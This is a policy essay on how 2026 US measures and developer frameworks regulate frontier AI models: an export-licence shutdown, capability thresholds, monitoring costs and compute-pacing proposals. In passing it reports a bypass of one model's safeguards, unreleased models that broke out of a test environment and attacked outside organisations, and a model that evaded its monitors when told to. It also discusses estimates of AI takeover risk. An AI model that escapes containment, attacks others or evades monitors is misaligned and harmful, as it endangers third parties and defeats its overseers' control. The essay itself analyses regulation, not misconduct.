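The United States has already imposed a licence requirement on AI models, under a law that Congress wrote for exports. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had launched the models days earlier and had no easy way to sort users by nationality. Late that night it disabled both for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Its older models, including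 Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reconstructs the 24 hours before the order. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to get around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury Secretary. It is unclear whether anyone else checked it. The concern was that users could get Fable 5 to do restricted cybersecurity work such as finding software vulnerabilities, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details. Anthropic and the government were already in conflict. The company had tried to restrict what the Pentagon could do with its models, and in March the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Rasser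 thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his argument does not depend on it.

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on "deemed export" rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rasser considers this a weak legal basis. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis he cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on an American server. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit, arguing that the order exceeded every power Congress had granted. The government withdrew the requirement a week later, but in late July Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled.

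Lutnick's letter of June 30 lifted the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the same day, after an 18-day interruption. The letter also allowed it to restore Mythos 5.

Press and legal accounts describe who lost access but don't estimate their losses, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's revenue gives a rough ceiling for its own loss. Sacra's figures imply revenue of about $11.5 billion for the second quarter, or $2.3 billion for 18 average days. The two models could have accounted for only part of that, because they were new and customers could fall back on older ones. Revenue then rose 47% in the third quarter, so any lasting damage to sales was small. Customers' losses are harder to bound because Anthropic's accounts don't show, for example, the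 working time lost by a firm that had just rebuilt a product around Fable 5. Some costs also outlasted the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls to check users' nationality.

The order named only two models and did not restrict American users. American users lost access anyway, because the only quick way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone.

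### Rules that only require disclosure

Other American measures of 2026 restrict developers far less. On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

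State laws are binding, but they mostly require developers to disclose information. California's law gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical incident, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. New York has a similar transparency law. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies as its main distinguishing feature. To comply with all three, a developer has to pay staff and auditors, a fixed cost it would also bear under licensing, but it doesn't have to wait for permission or risk being refused. The drawback is that none of these laws requires an official to review a model before its release. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked bill would both override them, as Hashim notes, so it matters more how well the federal power to block a model would work.

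### When a licence is cheaper than a ban

A simple model shows how delay and uncertainty affect a developer. Suppose a model would earn R, after running costs, over a commercial life of T months, and costs C to train. A release licence adds a compliance cost F, a review of d months and a probability p of refusal. If rivals' newer models end the commercial life on a fixed date, then

expected profit = (1 − p) × R × (1 − d/T) − C − F.

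If R is $6 billion, T is 12 months, C is $2 billion, F is $50 million and p is 5%, the developer makes $4 billion without any rule and nothing under a ban. With a one-month review it expects $3.2 billion, so the licence costs it about a fifth of what the ban would. With a six-month review it expects $0.8 billion. If the review takes longer than about eight months, the developer expects a loss and is better off not training the model, so the licence has the same effect as a ban. Even with a one-month review, the developer expects a loss if the chance of refusal is above about 63%.

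These invented figures probably overstate the harm from delay if every rival faces the same wait, because the model then stays competitive for longer. They understate it if nobody knows d or p in advance, because investors and customers would then plan for a bad outcome even if officials turned out to be quick and lenient.

The June order was worse than a slow review in one respect, because it came after release, when customers were already using the models. Anthropic had no published test to pass and officials had no deadline for deciding, so the company could not estimate d or p. For those 18 days, the licence requirement worked as a ban that also affected people the order did not name.

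Rasser wants Congress to replace such improvised orders with a permanent AI security review agency. It would evaluate security concerns through the same process for every frontier developer and have its own legal authority to impose proportionate emergency remedies. He also asks for serious funding, safeguards against capture and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. If an ally accepted American test results, a developer could avoid a second review there.

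One objection is that industry would capture such an agency, or that whoever held power would use it against political enemies. Rasser replies that the existing arrangement is already captured. In June, one company's unverified claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown, and a formal process would at least have tested the claim. He is right that private influence can affect these decisions even without an agency. But he has not shown that an agency would be harder to influence, and a permanent one would give whoever influenced it far more regular power. The government's AI testing centre offers little reassurance. Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that it has been renamed twice and is still part of Lutnick's Commerce Department.

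The FRONTIER Act would give developers some procedural protection. The Commerce Secretary would have to give written reasons for an order, state what would end it and hold a hearing if the developer asked for one. Orders could target particular users or uses instead of a whole model. The government could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act, although it might still try export controls if it cited some other danger. But the Commerce Secretary, who sent the June letter, would still make the final decision. A provisional order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as the June shutdown, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until a final order followed.

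Anthropic's leaked bill would take that power away from the Secretary and give it to a judge. Developers could be much surer that no official would suddenly shut them down, but the government would have to win a lawsuit before it could stop a model that really was dangerous. Anthropic's June framework suggests a compromise, in which the agency could act at once against an imminent risk, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. That would not prevent a mistaken shutdown, but it would set a known limit on how long one could last.

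## Where dangerous abilities and profitable abilities coincide

A capability threshold specifies which abilities would justify an official's decision to block a model. In principle, it could restrict dangerous abilities without restricting profitable ones, but only if they are different abilities. Whether they are varies by domain.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

The leading developers already set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. A model is rated "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it opens a new route. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

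Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers similar domains and adds large-scale manipulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic has restricted a model because of the risk of cyberattacks. The table summarizes the main thresholds.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon, or replaces the scarce experts needed to design a new one | High: helps novices make a known weapon. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one | Helps people with modest resources enough to add severe expected harm |
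| Software flaws | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of progress | Critical: outperforms human research scientists, or produces a model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 | Has substantially accelerated progress, or could replace any team improving AI |
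| Long autonomous work | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Under study, with no fixed level | Could evade basic oversight and undermine human control |

Most of these thresholds require the developer to add safeguards when a model crosses them, and few stop it from doing anything. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has reduced the risk sufficiently. Google must protect the parameters of a model at a critical level from theft. Before releasing the model outside the company, it must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the misuse domains, it may keep developing the model in the meantime. OpenAI's Critical level is stricter because the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

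Anthropic once made a similar promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research, but only while it clearly leads its competitors or in certain other cases that depend on what they do. Since Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise because competitors might continue, it evidently believes that the ability to automate AI research decides which developer wins.

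### Biology

The fear is that a small group, or a single person, could make a pathogen with a model's help. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, cite research in which AI models designed working viral genomes and outperformed virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. They consider biology harder to defend than software, because a company can patch a flaw before attackers learn of it, while protective equipment and other defences may come too late to stop an engineered virus.

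Drug companies want some of the same science. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth $82.5 million up front and up to about $2.9 billion more if the work succeeds. But Isomorphic uses specialised models of molecules, and a limit on general-purpose models might not apply to them. The sums are also small compared with Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter.

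Developers can try to separate dangerous uses from profitable ones by removing dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some models saw ordinary data, and others saw data from which an automated filter had removed documents about biological threats. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards were added after training, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

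This is the best evidence that a biological limit can be narrow, and it matters most for open-weight models, whose users can train refusals away. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and commercial models can search the web for it. The training runs were also small, at about 2 × 10²² FLOP by the six-times rule, or roughly a twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A much larger model might be able to work out what the filter removed by using the ordinary biology left in the training data.

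Developers can also block requests as they arrive. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller models that screen conversations for help with weapons, and exempts trusted users. The exemption matters because classifiers also block legitimate requests. Suppose a service gets a million legitimate biology requests and 100 dangerous ones, and its classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. That is 95 dangerous requests and 10,000 legitimate ones. If vetted universities and companies make 80% of the legitimate requests and the classifier skips them, the false alarms fall to 2,000. The total burden is modest in either case, but it falls heavily on people who work closest to the forbidden subject and have no institution to vouch for them.

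Dangerous and profitable abilities become harder to separate as the threshold rises. Most drug developers have little use for instructions for making a known pathogen. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a model that can do the work of leading specialists in designing, testing and formulating a new agent, and a company designing a vaccine or treatment needs many of those skills. Anthropic therefore plans to extend its protections to more kinds of use at that level. Banning the underlying ability would harm medicine far more than banning instructions for known pathogens.

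### Software flaws

Attackers and defenders both start by looking for software flaws that nobody has reported. Attackers then exploit the flaws and defenders repair them, though defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. Filtering the training data offers little help, because a model learns to find flaws from much the same code it uses to learn programming. Removing that code would probably make the developer's coding product worse.

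The defensive value is already large. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software. Defenders now struggle to repair flaws as fast as models find them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

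Both companies have therefore tried to restrict which customers get access instead of what the models can do. Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026 but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The June export order divided users more crudely, into Americans and foreigners. A foreign bank or hospital needs to find its own vulnerabilities as much as an American one does, so a list of approved users also determines which countries can defend themselves well. Woodward and Rogoyski's warning that a supplier state can revoke access applies most to cybersecurity.

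OpenAI's Astra was the first model that the company placed at its Critical level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Some training had already stopped because unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment in July and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company meant to release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run.

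That run restarted on August 28. On September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. During tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Two days later OpenAI released the model to the public (*Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after the first warning.

The public version refuses many cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for its predecessor. Full access went first to a small group that included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI would not name. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company conceded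 that the limits would prevent some legitimate security work. They could also interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

So the strictest rule in any of the three frameworks delayed a leading product by weeks and left most of its market intact. The rule did little commercial harm because OpenAI wrote the safeguards itself and judged them sufficient. If a law had forbidden the release of any model at the Critical level, even with safeguards, customers would have lost Astra's ordinary uses as well, because a model that can write software can also break it.

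Google similarly recommends only moderate security against theft for models with dangerous cyber abilities, partly because automated defences could make up for a leak and stronger protection would slow innovation. This reasoning is sound if defenders get the abilities as early as attackers do, but it is weaker for small firms and public bodies that get a model late and have nobody to install security fixes.

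### Long autonomous work

A model that works for many hours without supervision can complete a large software project, but it can also carry out an entire attack. OpenAI defines the worrying form of this ability as being able to complete a long series of actions sufficient to cause severe harm "without being directed by a human". The July incident, in which models cooperated across an OpenAI computing cluster before attacking others, was a first example of what such persistence can lead to.

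The research organisation METR measures a model's autonomy by how long a human would take to do the tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours, and Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least sixteen, near the limit of what METR could test. Anthropic estimates that task length has recently doubled about every four months. Models that can complete longer tasks also bring developers more revenue.

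No body of text teaches a model persistence the way virology papers teach it virology, so developers have nothing obvious to filter from the training data. Vetting customers doesn't solve the problem either, because a model could exceed its instructions while working for an honest customer. Developers can instead isolate an agent from the internet, give it few permissions and have other models monitor what it does.

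OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, so a company running $1 billion of monitored inference would pay about $200 million for the monitoring. Its monitors may also halt legitimate long-running tasks, and Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to.

A duty to monitor would therefore work like a substantial tax on agents. Limiting how long or how independently agents can work would be much more costly, because it would remove what distinguishes them from chatbots. None of the three companies has adopted such a limit. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a subject still under study and asks only for a report on safeguards against misbehaviour when a model reaches High or Critical in another domain.

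### Automated AI research

Developers hope to gain most from models that can do AI research, which is also the ability that people who fear rapid progress most want to limit. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level if it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. At that level, the framework requires only better security. A model reaches the Critical level if it fully automates AI research, as shown either by an agent that surpasses human research scientists or by the same progress taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

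Anthropic would count its threshold as crossed if automation doubled the rate of progress. AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the annual gain. Anthropic gives the example of a field that ordinarily improves ninefold in a year, through threefold growth in compute and threefold better algorithms. At double the rate, it would improve 81-fold in a year.

The companies have published considerable evidence of their progress. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, but Anthropic thinks the actual increase was somewhat smaller.

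Two of its experiments concern research itself. In one, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers took about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

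The other experiment tested judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's in 64% of cases. But at 127 moments when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI's results are similarly uneven. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that by November the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed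 at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Some researchers used $23,000 of agent computing a day, which suggests how much the company thinks the work is worth.

None of the three ways of separating uses works well here. Filtering out knowledge of AI research would also remove knowledge of programming and statistics. Safeguards at use would have to distinguish an engineer speeding up a training program from one speeding up any other program. Vetting fails because the feared user is the developer itself, rather than a stranger as in biology. The developer has the chips, the data and the strongest unreleased models, and is also the customer that profits most.

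A rule against automated research would also deprive safety research of automated help, unless officials could tell safety work from work that makes models more capable. The two often use the same experiments. OpenAI wants an automated researcher partly to work on alignment, the task of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and Anthropic's agents showed their skill on a safety question.

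### Whether to limit it now

People inside the industry are pressing for a limit. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

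Fist and Khan argue for preparing a limit because faster progress would bring dangers such as engineered viruses sooner and leave defenders less time. Models would also improve faster than the methods for controlling them, and a company that kept its best models for internal use could gain great power over everyone else. They want governments to define which research activities carry severe risk and to act only at those thresholds. Developers could then move staff and chips to applied tools, defences and safety work, so innovation as a whole need not slow.

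That last claim is too optimistic, because developers would already have moved their chips to applied tools if those paid better than building the next model. But part of what each developer gains from the next model comes at its rivals' expense, so a limit on all of them could cost the economy less than it appeared to cost any one company. Nobody has measured the difference. Amodei's proposed speed limits on self-improving AI rest on a similar hope that a rule for everyone would be tolerable even though a unilateral pause would not be.

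Sceptics doubt that there is much to limit. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that AI-written code is evidence of a helpful technology, not "a great leap". He also doubts that Anthropic really wants to slow down. The computer scientist Mark Riedl called the subject a "hype train". Anthropic's June warning came days after it had filed confidentially to go public, which gave it a reason to make its technology sound momentous. The management professor Ethan Mollick writes in *RSI Is the New AGI* that the warning contains some marketing but also many sincere beliefs.

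The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, but this counts running time, not discoveries (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's own figures suggest faster improvement in its recent models, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no acceleration as of August 2026.

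Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains how agents could do so much without transforming the overall pace. If AI makes a share a of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only five times faster. On this simple model, doubling the pace requires AI to take over at least half the work, and OpenAI's fivefold level requires at least four fifths. The actual speed-up would be smaller, because experiments also have to wait for chips. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

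The sceptics are right that no published figure shows AI research accelerating out of control. But this supports waiting only if a threshold would give warning in time, and the existing ones may not. OpenAI's speed threshold requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate. By then, the company would have done well over a year's worth of research at the old rate. Its other threshold, a superhuman research scientist, has no precise definition. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that self-improvement was the only tracked domain without outside evaluators in the GPT-5.5 safety report. To act on either threshold, a developer would have to declare, on its own evidence, that it must halt its most valuable project.

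The evidence therefore supports outside measurement now, which costs little, more strongly than a strict limit. In nonbinding statements, OpenAI writes that its reasons for automating research do not make rapid self-improvement "an outcome we should pursue", and Anthropic says it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

### How large the overlap is

| Domain | How far the two uses can be separated | Overlap |
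|---|---|---|
| Biology, known weapons | Well, by filtering data, screening requests and vetting laboratories | Small |
| Biology, new weapons | Partly, since drug and vaccine designers need similar skills | Moderate |
| Software flaws | Hardly by ability, but partly by customer | Large |
| Long autonomous work | Only by restricting and monitoring what agents do | Nearly complete |
| AI research | Hardly at all, since the developer is both the feared user and the main customer | Nearly complete |

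These ratings are judgements, and better filters or monitors could change them. They do suggest that rules against the different dangers in Stauffacher's proposed treaty would differ greatly in economic reach. A rule against helping people make biological weapons could come close to the narrow ban that supporters have in mind. A rule against losing control of advanced systems would have to cover autonomy and automated research. In those areas, the critics are almost entirely right that the systems that could cause the catastrophe are the ones that earn the money. A state could sign the biological part at little cost and still have good reason to ask how the rest would affect its industry.

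## Limiting training while leaving deployment free

Even where the same AI abilities are both dangerous and profitable, a government could let people keep using existing models and restrict only the development of more capable ones. This is the best reply to the objection about economic reach, because only a handful of developers would have to change what they do. Banks, hospitals and software companies could go on using the models they already pay for.

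Figures on computing power support the reply up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. Much of the rest went to cloud customers and to older kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend videos. If the five developers together used 40% and spent half to two thirds of it on research and training, a limit on development would directly affect 20% to 27% of the world's AI compute, which is a large share for a rule that names five firms.

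### Four options for American developers

The most detailed version of the idea is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026, about a week after the employees' open letter on pacing. The group's proposals, which it calls tentative, are meant to reduce the risk that people lose control of AI. It would start with the simplest option in the United States and hopes that an international agreement would follow.

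The simplest option is a temporary pause on training. Developers could use their compute only to run models for outside customers, and would have to leave the rest idle. The group thinks the government could impose this with almost no preparation, and regards it as a stopgap. It expects some progress to continue, because developers could generate and save data for later training, and their engineers would still find cheaper ways to run models.

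The second option allows training with a small share of a developer's compute. The developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check these percentages. The government would also measure what the models can do, and adjust the two minimums if progress was too fast or too slow.

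The duty to publish means regulators don't have to decide whether an experiment serves safety or capability, which the group thinks they could rarely tell. A developer that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. But a developer that must reveal its code will keep its best code out of the experiments, which makes the safety research less relevant to real systems. The group would therefore let developers withhold some things, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. It would start with a safety floor of about 5% and raise it only once the research seemed to be helping safety more than capability.

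The third option, an alternative to the second, would let developers use AI in AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would often get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The wait would also delay any attempt by a model to sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. The rule is a small burden if AI speeds up research only slightly, because an old model is then nearly as useful as a new one. The group therefore hopes that people who doubt rapid self-improvement could accept it. Auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

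The fourth option, which the group considers best in principle, sets a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an irreversible AI takeover. Their average estimate would have to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. The group concedes that this limit is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

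The 1% comes from an illustration in which moving from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of takeover. The group guesses that a ceiling could reduce the chance of takeover to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%, close to that guess. But a ceiling is supposed to slow development. If development took 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a combined risk of about 60%, so regulators would have to tighten the monthly limit as the schedule lengthened.

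A risk ceiling would encourage a developer to choose safer methods, even expensive ones, whereas compute floors only slow it down. The ceiling is also easier to abuse. An auditor can check what share of a company's chips serve customers, but a risk estimate is a judgement that the company could lobby to lower or a hostile government could push up. The government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 makes the danger from a hostile government hard to dismiss.

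The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to estimate how the 70% and 25% floors would affect the pace of progress. In its simulation, the floors took effect once AI fully automated software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The group assumed that published safety research would help capability research as much as another 5% of compute, so developers in effect kept 10% of compute for it. The floors slowed progress, but most of the extra time came at fairly low levels of capability. The group would rather have that time later, when the dangers are greater and AI systems can help more with safety. The nine-month rule came closer to this, allowing faster progress than the floors at first and slower progress afterwards. Because the inputs are the group's own forecasts, the simulation is better evidence for when each rule would slow progress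 than for how much.

Members disagree on whether to begin aggressive pacing now, but all support a moderate trial. The group favours starting with a safety floor of 5% to 20%.

### How developers divide their compute

How much a floor on compute for outside customers would restrict developers depends on how they use their compute now. Some goes to inference for customers, and the rest goes to research and development (R&D), which includes more than training the next product. Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, uses models to write synthetic training data, and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took up less than half of R&D compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A cap on large runs would leave most of the other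 research legal, while the floor would reduce the compute available for all R&D.

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale gives the most recent figures. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which is 27% of that total. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) likewise reports that less than a third went to serving customers.

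OpenAI's compute spending has shifted toward inference. In 2024 it spent about $4 billion on training and research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the split was roughly even by 2025.

| Developer and period | R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 70% | about 30% |
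| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about 70% | about 30% |
| Leading developer in 2027 (forecast) | about 80% | about 20% |

Anthropic's 2025 figures are also based on press reports, from which Epoch AI estimated $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference. The forecast in the last row is from *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario that members of the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It predicted that a leading developer would use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating data, 20% for training runs and 5% to 10% for running automated researchers. If developers move toward this split, a 70% floor will cut more of their research each year.

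These are shares of spending, and they depend on how accountants classify each chip. An auditor would need to know how each chip is actually used. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a public measure of compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it planned to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such figures. It expects its own numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

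### A developer under the 70% floor

Suppose a developer has computing power equal to a million H100 chips, somewhat less than Epoch AI estimates Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The developer initially uses 30% of it to serve customers and 70% for R&D.

| Use | Chips now | Under the 70% and 25% floors | Under a full pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 300,000 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
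| Published safety research | 0 | 250,000 | 0 |
| Other research and training | 700,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

Under the floors, the developer can serve 2.3 times as many requests, but its compute for improving its models falls by 93%. The fall is smaller if some of the original 700,000 chips were already used for safety research. A developer that began with an even split would have 40% more inference capacity and 90% less compute for improving its models.

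With 50,000 chips at half utilisation, the developer could still repeat Grok 4's training run, the largest known, in about eight months if it ran no experiments in the meantime. Its own use of AI would also count towards the same 5%, because staff are not outside customers. A company whose models write most of its code would have to choose between training and building products.

The floors would also restrict research less as developers bought more chips. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the developer's computing power also grew fourfold a year, 5% of it would equal the original 700,000 chips in just under two years. A regulator that wanted to hold research compute down would have to keep raising the floors or set a limit in chips instead of percentages.

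Selling 2.3 times as much inference would bring in more revenue unless the average price fell by more than 57%. Anthropic has room to cut prices, since its first-half revenue of $16.3 billion was nearly seven times the cost of serving customers. But that margin also pays for research, salaries and chips that the company has already ordered. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for even if customers use little of it. A developer in that position would badly need buyers for the capacity that the floor released.

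### What existing models are still worth

There are good reasons to expect buyers for the added capacity. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so a 2.3-fold increase amounts to about seven months of growth at that rate. However, demand grew while better models kept arriving, and some of it was surely for those models.

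Many organisations have also barely begun to use the models already available. It takes time to retrain staff, connect a model to company records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. If a company could usefully give a model 10% of its office work but has so far given it only 2%, the company's use could grow fivefold without any new model.

Prices for existing models could keep falling as well. In the year Li studied, the industry's raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of it supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. A training limit need not stop chip makers and engineers from making further such gains. Developers could also build better tools around an unchanged model, such as by giving it a longer record of a project or having a second copy check its work.

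However, customers move quickly to whichever model they prefer. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to reportedly $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*. Its share of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from about 30% to about 62% over the same period. OpenAI also grew, so much of Anthropic's growth came from new spending rather than customers switching, but most of the new spending went to Anthropic. Customers could leave just as quickly, because most can cut their usage with little or no notice. In June they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly two months of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

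Anthropic's sales grew by almost half in the third quarter, even though it had fallen behind its competitors and many users found its models disappointing. This was much slower than in the first quarter, when its revenue more than tripled on an annualised basis. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to the weaker practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to those of OpenAI and others, though he also mentions claims that summer is a slow season. OpenAI's Astra can explain only part of the slowdown, since it went on sale four weeks before the quarter ended.

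Growth like that is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model becomes worthless once a better one appears. If a limit applied to all developers, nobody would release a better model, so the existing ones would keep their customers for longer. Pausing alone would be much worse for a company. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve itself, and treats pacing as something for the whole industry to do together.

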